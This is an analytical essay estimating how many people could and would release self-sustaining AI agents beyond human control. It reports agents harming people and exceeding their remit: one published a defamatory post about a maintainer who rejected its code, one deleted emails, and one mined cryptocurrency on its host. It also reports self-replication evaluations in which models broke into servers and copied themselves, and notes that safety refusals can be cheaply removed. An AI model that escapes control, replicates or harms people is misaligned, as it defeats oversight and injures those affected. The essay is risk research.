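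The number of producers is a poor guide to the number of users, because anyone can download a modified model without knowing how to modify one. It is more useful as a rough minimum for the number of people who can handle open-weight models with some confidence, since most of them never publish a modified one. Even that minimum depends on the tools available. After a program that reduced the modification to a single command came out in late 2025, output rose from about 89 new models a month to 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 in four and a half months. The new program probably explains much of this growth, since hundreds of people are unlikely to have mastered how AI models work internally in that time.

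10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend modified models. Their developers are nearer to tier 2 because they have connected a model to other software. But 37% of the projects are general chatbots, which answer questions and do not act on their own, and the count leaves out private projects. The public record therefore shows a few thousand people with roughly the right skills, but the true number could be several hundred times higher.

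### What the agent has to do for itself

Even a skilled person can release an agent that gets stuck within an hour. This hardly matters for a short-lived release, because the agent only has to keep running. A self-sustaining agent has to handle whatever happens after the person has left, so an estimate for tier 3 needs evidence about the agent as well as the person.

Air and colleagues credit METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, with first treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat, which METR called "rogue replication" in November 2024. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the necessary abilities into four areas: obtaining resources, stealing the model's weights (unnecessary with an open-weight model), copying the agent to new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The five leading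 models tested in the original study completed many of the tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up agents that would last. The researchers concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

Scores have risen quickly since. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But the Institute considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and the Institute used simulated payment and cloud services where it could. A real agent would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

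The UK AI Security Institute tested the steps separately, so failures are more informative than successes. An agent that cannot complete a necessary step cannot complete the whole process, but one that can complete every step may still fail to combine them. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It might do better if it could retry failed steps, or worse if a failure led someone to discover it.

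The average score also overstates how useful the agent would be to someone who releases it deliberately. In the Institute's tests, models did best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and to keep access to the computers holding the copies. A person can provide the first machine and some money before leaving, but the agent would then have to copy itself and keep that access without help.

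Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, went further by testing a whole sequence in which an agent had to break into another server and set up a working copy of a model there. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, leaving out those in which the model refused:

| Model | How people can obtain it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 19% |
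| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 33% |

The hosted models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. An estimate of what a determined releaser could achieve can reasonably leave out refusals, because the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove them from open-weight models. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines on three continents without human help after the first instruction.

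The researchers made the task much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew which server to attack. The agent needed a server with a processor powerful enough to run the model, and Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet would probably be the main obstacle. The experiment did not test whether an agent could earn money or survive attempts to remove it. It is therefore good evidence that available models can copy themselves under favourable conditions, but little evidence of whether they could last.

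Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals who use agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. Criminals who stay in control of their agents are not releasers, but they practise many of the skills that tier 3 requires and have access to the same models.

If no available model can do its part, tier 3 is empty, however many skilled people there are. Esvelt's count was zero for the same reason until somebody published a suitable virus. The tests described here cannot settle whether tier 3 is still empty, especially since most of them took place before developers released stronger models. An estimate can give the number of people who would be able if a suitable model were available and, separately, the probability that one is. If 1,000 people have the skills and there is a one in five chance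 that a suitable model is available, the expected number of able people is 200, but the actual number is either 1,000 or zero.

### What computing power costs

Righetti's attackers needed laboratory equipment worth at least $10,000. An agent's releaser can rent what they need by the hour. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on one A100, an Nvidia processor for data centres, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. The larger Qwen model needed two of the newer H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. At those prices, running one agent continuously would cost about this much:

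| Hardware | Three days | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $70–140 | $730–1,460 | $8,800–17,500 |
| Two H100s | $360–580 | $3,700–5,800 | $44,000–70,000 |

Most professional developers in rich countries could pay for three days on either, so money excludes few people from tier 2. It might exclude more students, and more developers in low-wage countries, though some could use a university's or an employer's machines.

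A year on the larger machine costs as much as many developers earn, so money is a serious constraint for tier 3. To stay on one A100, a self-sustaining agent would have to earn $24 to $48 a day after its other expenses, and the same amount again for each copy it makes on a rented machine. The releaser only has to cover the bills until the income starts, but nobody can know in advance when or whether it will.

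The choice of model also affects the cost. Air and colleagues point out that the smaller Qwen models would fit on a high-end gaming graphics card, while the most capable models may need specialised equipment. The modified models that are easiest to run are smaller still. 10a Labs found that 41% of entries had between three and eight billion parameters, less than a third of the number in the smallest model in Air and colleagues' experiment. Many people who own a modified model may therefore have one too weak for a difficult release, and the hardware for a stronger one would cost more.

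### One chain from developers to releasers

One can use these pieces to narrow down the number of developers step by step, as Esvelt did with doctorates. In the illustrative chain below, only the first number comes from data, and the fractions are guesses.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Writes software | – | 48,400,000 |
| Could start a ready-made agent without help | 1 in 2 | 24,200,000 |
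| Could run an open-weight model as an agent | 1 in 10 | 2,420,000 |
| Could set it up to work unattended for days | 1 in 2 | 1,210,000 |
| Could pay for a few days of computing | 4 in 5 | 968,000 |
| Could protect it against attempts to remove it | 1 in 20 | 48,400 |
| Could set it up to earn and spend money | 1 in 10 | 4,840 |
| Could pay the bills until it supports itself | 1 in 4 | 1,210 |

The roughly 1,200 people who remain at the end make up tier 3 if a suitable model exists. Subtracting them from the 968,000 who can manage a short release leaves about 967,000 in tier 2. Subtracting the 968,000 from the 24.2 million who can start a ready-made agent leaves about 23.2 million in tier 1. If no suitable model exists, the 1,200 belong in tier 2 for now.

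Each fraction has to describe the people who met all the earlier requirements, not developers in general. The 1 in 20 for security skills is a rough estimate for all developers, based on there being about 11 security workers for every 100 developers, perhaps half of whom do hands-on technical work. But people who can already keep an agent running unattended probably know more about security than the average developer. If 1 in 5 of them had the skills, tier 3 would grow to 4,840. The fraction for money has the same problem, because people with advanced technical skills tend to earn more than others.

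The starting number matters less than the guesses applied to it. Replacing SlashData's 48.4 million with JetBrains' 19.6 million professionals would reduce every later figure by about 60%, to 392,000 people able to manage at least a short release and 490 in tier 3. That reduction is probably too large, because the amateurs it excludes are less likely to meet the later requirements. A single guess can easily be wrong by more than this. If 1 in 100 developers who can start a ready-made agent could also run an open-weight model as one, instead of 1 in 10, both figures in the original chain would fall by 90%.

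Halstead and Righetti's survey suggested there are about a million hobbyist hackers, which is close to the number in tier 2. The match gives little support to the chain, because the groups differ and both numbers rest on judgement. OpenClaw is a slightly better check on tier 1. Half a million copies are visible on the internet and perhaps millions are installed, so the estimate that 23 million people could start such an agent is plausible. The true number could also be several times larger, since many people who can install a program never do.

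The chain counts people by what they can do today, but a yearly estimate covers people who have months to learn. In the chain, a tenth of those who can start a ready-made agent can also run an open-weight model. If half could learn to do so within a month, the number able to manage at least a short release would rise from 968,000 to 4.8 million, and tier 3 would rise from 1,210 to about 6,000 if the later fractions stayed the same. Those fractions would probably fall somewhat, because the newcomers would have less experience.

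If N includes these learners, the follow-through rate must be lower, because many of them would give up during the month of study, judging by Righetti's drop-out figures. If N counts only people who are able today, it should be increased to include anyone who becomes willing first and then learns the skill.

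## Estimating how many have malicious intent

If about 968,000 people could carry out at least a short release, as in the illustrative chain, the next input is the share of them who would do it to cause harm. Malicious releases are too new for anyone to have measured this share directly. The usual substitute is a base rate, which is how often people in some known population, called the reference class, commit a comparable act. Working out a base rate takes a number of acts, a number of people and a period:

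**rate = acts ÷ (people × years)**

The estimate of w, the share of able people who are willing, depends heavily on which people the rate covers. A rate among all adults mixes willingness with ability, because some of those who never acted may have wanted to but lacked the means. A rate among people who already have the means is closer to w, but records of completed acts still leave out people who were willing and gave up. The observed rate therefore estimates w × f, where f is the follow-through rate. Multiplying it by f again would count the drop-outs twice, unless releasing an agent takes much more work than the act in the reference class.

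### Killers and terrorists

Righetti collects several rates of violence to judge how many people might try to cause an epidemic. The United States had 845 mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, of which 158 took place in public. He divides by 250 million adults and 42 years:

**158 / (250,000,000 × 42) = 0.015 per million people a year**

This is one person in 66 million. Counting all 845 shootings gives one in 12 million. Both true rates are somewhat higher because there were fewer adults in 1976. Applying these rates to other countries would give an overestimate, since mass shootings are four to six times as common in the United States as in the rest of the world.

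Base rates can also change quickly. One count of American serial killers fell from 768 in the 1980s to 117 in the early 2010s. If each count covers ten years, the rate fell from 0.3 to 0.05 per million adults a year.

Terrorists who sought mass casualties are rarer. A database of plots involving unconventional weapons lists 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those with a known education had a degree. Applying that share to all 13 gives 6.5 people, which Righetti divides by 21 million science and engineering graduates and 30 years to get 0.01 per million a year. Not all of these people wanted to kill on a large scale. Rose Hadshar, who read case studies for Righetti, looked for people who would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She estimated that about 2.5 graduates fit this description between 1970 and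 2024, or 0.002 per million a year, though most of the cases she found were only possible matches.

Righetti's own estimate relies partly on plots to assassinate the US president. There have been 32 since the Second World War, in an adult population that averaged about 175 million:

**32 / (175,000,000 × 79) = 0.0023 per million people a year**

That is roughly one in 400 million, the figure in his appendix. In his main text, he gives 32 in 400 million, apparently by mistake, and uses it to support a rate of about 0.1 per million for epidemic terrorism. The correct figure would support a rate about 30 times lower.

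### From belief to action

Another way to estimate a rate is to start with people who already have a motive. Righetti uses opinion polls to estimate that about 185,000 Americans think suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified. About 29 Americans a year joined jihadist organisations between 2001 and 2017, or one for every 6,300 people with that opinion. Deadly jihadist attacks in the United States averaged 1.6 a year, or one for every 115,000 such people. He also estimates that about 450,000 Americans on the far right consider political murder justified. Each year there was one far-right attack or plot for every 22,000 of these people, and one killing for every 650,000.

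Some people answer such polls jokingly or carelessly, and some attackers may be outside the group polled. Even so, far more people express such views than act on them. If 1% of programmers said in a survey that they would like an AI agent to destroy civilisation, it would be a mistake to use 1% as w.

### Cybercrime

People who commit computer crimes might be a better reference class, since they have technical skill and act from a distance. Researchers can survey people about whether they have broken into a computer in the past year, or count the suspects police identify, but the two methods can give very different rates. In a hypothetical population of a million young people, if 1% of those surveyed admitted to an offence in the past year and police identified 50 suspects that year, the annual rate would be 10,000 per million from the survey and 50 per million from the police data.

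The survey and police figures could both be accurate. The survey would include a teenager who guessed a sibling's password, while the police would miss most offenders whose victims never noticed, never complained or lived in another country. Neither figure measures how many people would start something destructive that they could not stop. A useful survey would have to ask specifically whether people would do this, and count only those with the skill to do it.

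Halstead and Righetti's survey addresses the question more directly, although its answers are judgements rather than records of offences. They imply that, out of every million hobbyist hackers, 2.3 to 4.6 a year would be willing to launch a destructive worm.

### Pilots who crashed deliberately

An airline pilot can kill everyone on board within minutes and needs no weapon, accomplice or special preparation. Dividing the number of deliberate crashes by the number of pilots therefore gives the rate at which people who are able to kill many others choose to do so.

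*Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi, 2016) searched medical literature, accident databases and news reports and found six cases between 1982 and 2015, excluding terrorism, in which an airline pilot deliberately crashed a passenger plane. Three of the six are marked "probable". Intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) lists the same six cases over 40 years and more than a billion flights.

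The number of pilots is harder to establish. Righetti multiplies a recent estimate of 333,000 pilots by 54 years to get 18 million pilot-years, or one crash per three million pilot-years. But there were far fewer pilots in 1970, so his rate is too low. AOPA, an American pilots' association, puts the current number of commercial aviation pilots at 382,000. This figure comes from the training company CAE, which calculates how many pilots the world's aircraft require rather than counting them.

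Kenedi reports that commercial flights roughly doubled between 1998 and 2014, from 18 million to 36.5 million a year. If the number of pilots also doubled every 16 years and reached 382,000 in 2025, there were 191,000 in 2009, about 96,000 in 1993 and 48,000 in 1977. Adding up the number of pilots in each year from 1970 to 2025 gives about eight million pilot-years.

**6 / 8,000,000 = 0.75 per million pilots a year**

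This rate is one in 1.3 million, more than twice Righetti's. The start date has little effect on the rate because few of the pilot-years fall in the 1970s. Starting in 1982 would raise it only to 0.8 per million.

Six events leave a good deal of uncertainty. Calculated in the same way as for Endo's single case, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 11.8 crashes, or 0.33 to 1.5 per million pilots a year. Changing which crashes count moves the rate by a similar amount:

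| Crashes counted | Number | Rate per million pilots a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those not marked "probable" | 3 | 0.37 | 0.10–0.96 |
| All six | 6 | 0.75 | 0.33–1.5 |
| All six and two unresolved cases | 8 | 1.0 | 0.50–1.8 |

The unresolved cases are China Eastern flight 5735 in 2022 and Air India flight 171 in 2025. American data released in May 2026 show that both fuel switches on the China Eastern plane moved to the cutoff position at cruising altitude, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026). China has not published a full report. The Air India plane's switches also moved to cutoff, just after take-off, and The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* says investigators increasingly suspect deliberate action by a pilot. The captain's family and Indian pilots' associations reject this, according to Hindustan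 Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'*. There was still no full report on that crash in August 2026, according to aero.de's *Indien* (2026).

These intervals assume that crashes are independent, but publicity may produce imitators. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that in American private flying, suicides made up 3.7 times their usual share of fatal accidents in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The share was nearly back to normal by the third year. The first-year figure is based on only four suicides. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found that suicides in the United States went from six in 1,292 fatal accidents to three in 454 after a Germanwings co-pilot killed 150 people in 2015, but three suicides are too few to establish an increase. If airline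 crashes cluster, the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

The pilot rate is also an imperfect measure of hatred, because many of the six pilots had problems at work, with money, in relationships or with their mental health, and may mainly have wanted to die. *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* gives a similar rate for murder-suicide in Switzerland in 2001, at one offender per million people. The match may be a coincidence, because most murder-suicides involve relatives or close acquaintances, and the Swiss rate amounts to only about seven offenders in a country of about seven million people.

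Airlines and regulators screen pilots for mental illness, which probably lowers their rate. Even so, *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression among pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1% of airline pilots had recently thought about harming themselves or being better off dead. That implies about 55,000 pilots with such thoughts for every one who deliberately crashes a passenger plane in a given year.

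### Laboratory insiders

Biological researchers are a second group with the means to kill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American anthrax researcher, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before any trial.

A rate based on one case depends heavily on who counts as an insider. If Righetti's figure of 150,000 PhDs in laboratory biology had held for the 50 years from 1975, one attack would give a rate of 0.13 attacks per million PhDs a year. But most biologists have never handled anthrax. If only 1,000 people had access to it at any given time, a number chosen for illustration, the rate would be 20 per million a year, or 150 times higher.

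The smaller group seems more relevant, since its members had the means. However, anthrax researchers come to mind as a reference class only because one of them is the suspect. A fair calculation would also include other jobs in which someone could kill many people, such as running a chemical plant or a city's water supply, and many of those jobs may have no known cases. Leaving them out makes the rate too high. The same objection applies to pilots, although six cases are harder to explain by selection than one.

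Ivins may not belong in the calculation, because his suspected motive was to win support for his research on an anthrax vaccine, and he didn't need to kill large numbers of people to do that. Adding Endo would double the rate, but his motive was very different.

### Missing and disputed cases

Public records miss many people who plan an attack and then abandon it. At the end of September 2026, a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with the cockpit's crash axe on a flight to Tel Aviv, according to UAE authorities. Passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. The Indian Express' *Flydubai Omani co-pilot Hamam al-Hammami planned Tel Aviv crash before hiring* (2026) relays claims by Israeli officials that he had meant to crash an earlier flight but changed his mind, apparently because he knew someone on board. If these claims, which no court has tested, are true, he was able and willing to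 crash a flight that landed normally, and nobody would have known if he had not tried again.

The officials also say that, before flydubai hired him, he planned the attack and looked for airlines that flew to Tel Aviv. Fortune's *FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit’s crash axe to try seizing control of flight* (2026) reports that Oman had already barred him from flying over concerns about extremist views. If the officials are right, he took the job to carry out the attack, rather than becoming willing to attack after years of flying.

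Even when an attack succeeds, investigators still have to work out the motive. American investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir flight 990 to the co-pilot's actions but did not determine his motive, and Egypt never accepted that he was suicidal. Kenedi thinks American investigators identify suicide only when the evidence is incontrovertible, so the known cases are a minimum. Investigators may also be quicker to suspect suicide if they find a note or traces of drugs, which would distort any profile of the offenders. If someone released an AI agent, investigators would have to distinguish malice from curiosity or carelessness, and a releaser who is still alive could lie about their motive.

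### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main rates for the general public or graduates (first four rows), people with relevant skills or means (next three), and people with a motive (last row).

| Reference class | Acts | People × years | Rate per million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots to kill the US president | 32 | 175 million × 79 | 0.002 |
| Graduates who sought biological agents | 6.5 | 21 million × 30 | 0.01 |
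| Public mass shootings, US | 158 | 250 million × 42 | 0.015 |
| Serial killers, US, 1980s | 768 | 250 million × 10 | 0.3 |
| Biologists, anthrax letters | 1 | 150,000 × 50 | 0.13 |
| Airline pilots | 6 | 8 million pilot-years | 0.75 |
| Hobbyist hackers willing to launch a worm (judgement) | 2.3–4.6 | 1 million × 1 | 2.3–4.6 |
| Deadly attacks, relative to Americans who condone suicide bombing | 24 | 185,000 × 15 | 9 |

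The severity of the act explains part of the spread in rates. Among far-right Americans who condone political murder, attacks and plots were about 30 times as common as killings. But severity cannot explain why the rate for pilots is 50 times the rate for public mass shooters, since the six crashes killed an average of 95 people each. Ready access to the means is a more plausible explanation, because a pilot is already at the controls, while a shooter has to obtain weapons, choose a place and go there.

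Danger to the offender matters less than one might expect, because even certain death does not deter someone who is suicidal. The chance of being caught beforehand probably matters more for acts that take long preparation. This risk may help explain why plots against the president, who has armed guards, are so rare, although such plots also require a grievance against one particular person.

Physical presence is another barrier. A mass shooter has to face the victims, a pilot sits behind a closed door, and a hacker may be on another continent. The rates rise in that order, but the groups also differ in skill, motive and data quality, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in rates comes from distance.

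### Whether the rates apply to software

There are good reasons to expect a higher rate among people able to release AI agents than among pilots. They can release an agent from home for the price of a few days' computing, never see a victim, and claim afterwards that it was an accident. No doctor screens them, and no colleague is there to intervene. Five of Kenedi's six pilots appear to have waited until they were alone in the cockpit, and in the sixth case the crew's resistance saved 147 people. Someone who releases an agent can be alone whenever they like and can try again if the first attempt fails.

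However, most criminals and terrorists have little use for an agent that nobody controls. An extortionist has to be able to call off an attack, or the victim has no reason to pay. A political group wants to choose its targets, and an uncontrolled agent might harm the group's own supporters, as a contagious disease might. The main exception is a person who expects to be arrested or to die and wants the attack to continue afterwards.

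That leaves mostly people who want destruction for its own sake, and it is unclear how many there are. In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online discussion about people who might seize control of a very powerful AI system, one participant worries about the kind of person who becomes a mass shooter. Another replies that hardly anyone can mainly want to cause suffering, because such people could already use far more effective methods than a shooting, and we do not see them doing so. A third adds that mass shooters typically have a violent and traumatic past, are in a short-term crisis and have easy access to guns.

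These replies are good reasons not to assume that every mass shooter wants to destroy the world, but they do not show that a mass shooter would refuse an easy way to do more harm. If the crisis lasts a few days, someone has time to start a ready-made agent but not to build one that can sustain itself. Rates based on mass shooters or suicidal pilots are therefore more relevant to short-lived releases.

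Another participant suggests that 1% of people would act malevolently if they had the chance, because about 1% are psychopaths. This is over 13,000 times the yearly pilot rate, but it is the share of people with a personality trait rather than a yearly rate. Someone in the discussion also points out that psychopaths tend to be selfish, which is different from wanting to hurt people. A selfish person would usually prefer an agent that still takes orders.

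The pilot rate is a reasonable middle value because it comes from recorded acts by people who all had the means, and because the arguments for adjusting it point in both directions. A plausible range is much wider than its confidence interval. At the low end, malicious releases might be as rare as graduates who seek biological agents, at 0.01 per million a year. At the high end, the rate might be 10 per million, about twice the upper figure for hobbyist hackers. Applying these rates to the illustrative counts of able people gives the following expected malicious releases a year:

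| Able people | At 0.01 per million | At 0.75 per million | At 10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 968,000 (at least a short release) | 0.01 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 1,210 (self-sustaining agent) | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

The estimate in the second row is probably too high because it doesn't account for people who give up during months of work. But it could be far too low if people who want to cause destruction deliberately learn the skills.

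## Estimating how many would release an agent for other reasons

At the middle rate for malice, the roughly 968,000 people able to manage at least a short release would together carry out fewer than one release a year. But people who don't want to hurt anyone may still release an agent because they are curious or careless, hope to make money, or believe that an AI should be free. These motives are far more common than a wish for mass death, so they could lead to more releases even if only a tiny share of the people who have them ever act on them.

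The rates worked out here are releases per million able people a year, so they already include the follow-through rate f.

### Curiosity and pranks

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security, and he tried to avoid overloading the machines it reached. The program checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Morris worried that administrators would block the program by making it look as if a copy was already there, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and thousands of computers slowed down or crashed. At Morris's request a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the program, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late.

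Morris did not mean to cause damage, but he knowingly released a program he could not shut down. His case cannot be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many people could have done the same in 1988.

The virus writers of the 1990s are better documented. Sarah Gordon, in *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994), reasoned that there were at most 4,500 of them, one for each known virus, and probably fewer because some had written several. About 150 viruses were "in the wild", or spreading among ordinary users, and she guessed that 100 different people had written these. The share of writers with a virus in the wild was therefore about 2% if each had written one virus, or 22% if each had written ten and there were only 450 writers.

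To turn these numbers into a yearly rate, one also needs the number of people who could have written a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that there were five million, and count the eight years since the first virus for IBM personal computers appeared in 1986. The first line below includes only authors whose viruses were spreading, and the second includes every possible author:

**100 / (5,000,000 × 8) = 2.5 per million people a year**

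**4,500 / (5,000,000 × 8) = 113 per million people a year**

The true release rate probably lies between these two figures. The first is too low because many released viruses never spread. *Throwback Thursday* (Gordon, 1999) describes some writers who kept their viruses to themselves or sent them only to anti-virus researchers, so the second is too high. If only one million people had the skill, both rates would be five times higher.

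The share of viruses that spread fell from 2.2% in 1993 (71 out of about 3,200) to 0.5% in 1999 (about 150 out of 30,000). The number that spread roughly doubled over the same period, so a falling share doesn't guarantee fewer incidents.

Many of these writers were not malicious, but some were, so part of the rate belongs under malice. The Register's *Virus writers have girlfriends* (2005) reports that Gordon had by then interviewed over a hundred virus writers and found that they varied widely in age, education, income and social skills. She rejected the idea that most wrote viruses to make money. In her 1994 study, a 16-year-old called destructive code unethical and said he felt "almost sorry" for the people his viruses infected. Three or four of his twenty or so viruses had still reached the wild, and he had shared the others on underground bulletin boards.

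Gordon's evidence has weaknesses. Only 18 of her 64 responses were completed questionnaires. Another 43 were conversations with people who declined the questionnaire, and three were hostile replies. She could not confirm that everyone had written the viruses they claimed. The people willing to talk to a researcher may also have been friendlier than the rest.

It is unclear whether curiosity would lead to more releases of agents than it did of viruses. Releasing an agent takes less skill than writing a virus, since someone else has already written the program, but keeping an agent running costs money. Pranksters who only want an audience may also prefer to fake a release, because they can get one without giving up control. The people behind ChaosGPT arguably did this by using a hosted model. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54% of the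 activity came from humans posing as bots.

Scientific curiosity may be a more persistent motive. Several virus writers told Gordon that self-copying code could help them explore artificial life, though she thought real artificial life experiments had little in common with virus writing. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers deployed AI agents on the open internet as a form of artificial life. The agents had limited budgets, and when money ran short they changed how they worked instead of stopping. An experiment like this is not a release as long as the researchers can end it, but a hobbyist who repeats it at home might give up the ability to stop the agents, thinking it spoils the experiment.

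### Careless operators

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and a blog post attacking him appeared under the agent's name. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to the story on 12 February.

The agent's operator came forward a few days later but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Public information about the operator comes mostly from their own statement, which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they usually sent the agent messages of five to ten words, and when it told them about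 a comment, they told it to respond without asking. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

Nobody can check this account. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand. The timing supports the first explanation, because the agent's code submission, attack and later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

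Even if the agent acted alone, this was probably not a release. Its GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, which suggests the operator could have stopped it all along. But the operator had made it harder for outsiders to intervene by switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) counts this attack as one of three incidents in three weeks. In the other two, the Meta safety director's agent deleted her emails, and a Chinese agent reportedly used its host system's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The article appeared on 27 March, more than six weeks after Willison's post, so the incidents were more spread out than it suggests. None of the three shows a person knowingly accepting that an agent could become impossible to stop.

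These cases show that people leave agents unsupervised, but an estimate also requires knowing how often they leave them with no working means of control. Hosting companies could measure this by counting servers where an agent is still active months after its owner last logged in. Researchers could also survey operators about whether they have ever tested their off switch. Nobody appears to have published either figure.

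For now, the rate of careless release is a guess. Suppose that one in ten able people leaves an agent running unattended at some point in a year. Suppose also that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of them set it up so that they cannot stop it, perhaps by paying in advance and discarding the password. Perhaps between one in ten and one in two of that group know the risk and go ahead, and only they count as releasers. The lowest values give 10 careless releasers per million able people a year, and the highest give 500.

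### Agents that nobody is meant to control

In cryptocurrency, giving up control of an agent can attract investors. They worry that a project's founders will sell their holdings and disappear, and that danger seems to go away if only the agent holds the keys to its funds.

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied people who build such agents. They interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers, recruited by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, and analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels. The main motive was distrust of people. Interviewees said that humans cheat and that centralised companies have too much power, and they considered a tamper-proof agent more trustworthy. Hu, Liu and Rong also mention resistance to censorship and the hope of running AI as a shared public resource. These builders have reasons of principle, as well as profit, to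 build such agents.

The artist Andy Ayrey created the best-known early example, Truth Terminal, as performance art. The chatbot had its own social media account and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Fans then launched a cryptocurrency around it that reached a peak value of $1 billion. Once the agent had become rich, Ayrey considered increasing human oversight by setting up a charitable trust with a board of trustees to guide it.

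Some builders deliberately lock themselves out of their agents by running them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. One interviewee built an agent whose developer could not get into its email or Twitter account. If the agent also uses cryptocurrency to pay for computing on a network of machines owned by many different people, there may be no company that can easily shut it down.

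Hu and colleagues write that thousands of these agents are in use and that, by default, they have no off switch, but their interviewees describe more human control than that. Several said that people can disable an agent by withdrawing the services it depends on, and one expected most current agents to "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". Another had added an off switch that stops any agent whose market value falls for two weeks. A third felt legally responsible for an agent because their team still controlled whether it ran. The interviewees work in this industry and benefit from making their products sound independent, so they are more convincing when they admit to keeping control than when they claim to have given it up.

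Other work also suggests that few of the thousands are beyond control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that owning a wallet does not make an agent independent, because its operator can still shut down the model or the servers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry where agents can record an identity on several blockchains, and found that most identities never became active agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description of the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls agents that can pay for and extend their own operation a "near-term possibility", which implies that they did not yet exist.

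For a rough rate, suppose that 2,000 people deployed these agents in the 15 months between Truth Terminal's debut in June 2024 and September 2025. If one in 1,000 of them truly gave up control, that is two people, or 1.7 a year for every million able people. If one in ten did, the rate is about 165. An interview study with 13 participants cannot narrow this range. Someone would have to randomly sample the agents and find out who could still turn each one off.

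People other than builders might also profit. Within two hours of Shambaugh's story spreading online, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Shambaugh suspects this was the work of opportunists with no connection to the operator. If notorious agents regularly make money for somebody, a person might release one just to profit from the publicity.

### Conviction and the unilateralist's curse

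Some people believe that AI systems deserve freedom or should eventually replace humanity. Others may think that an uncontrolled agent would do good, for instance by giving away the money it earns. People in any of these groups could release an agent believing they were doing the right thing, and some would be mistaken about its effects.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises in such cases. When many people can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do good, the action happens if just one of them approves. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone badly overestimates the good the action would do.

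Suppose that releasing an agent would have a value of −3, where zero is neutral and negative numbers are harmful. Each person estimates this value with a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −4 and −2. Anyone whose estimate is above zero releases the agent. About one person in 740 overestimates the value by enough to do so, which is more than three standard deviations. The chance that at least one person releases the agent is 1.3% in a group of ten, 13% in a group of 100, and 74% in a group of 1,000. The average estimate in the largest group would still be very close to −3.

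The next table applies the same calculation to the illustrative counts of able people, with different degrees of harm.

| True value of a release | Share who wrongly approve | Expected releasers among 1,210 people | Expected releasers among 968,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1,350 per million | 1.6 | 1,307 |
| −4 | 32 per million | 0.04 | 31 |
| −5 | 0.3 per million | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

If errors follow a bell curve, the number of mistaken releasers falls very quickly as the harm becomes more obvious. But extreme opinions about AI may be more common than they would be under a bell curve, in which case the figures in the bottom row are too low. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because programmers read the same articles and discuss them with one another, which can correct mistakes but can also spread them.

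The table gives a number of people rather than a yearly rate. If each person decides only once, the 31 people in the middle row produce 31 releases in total, and later releases come only from newcomers. If people reconsider whenever a better open-weight model appears, each new model gives everyone another chance to make the mistake.

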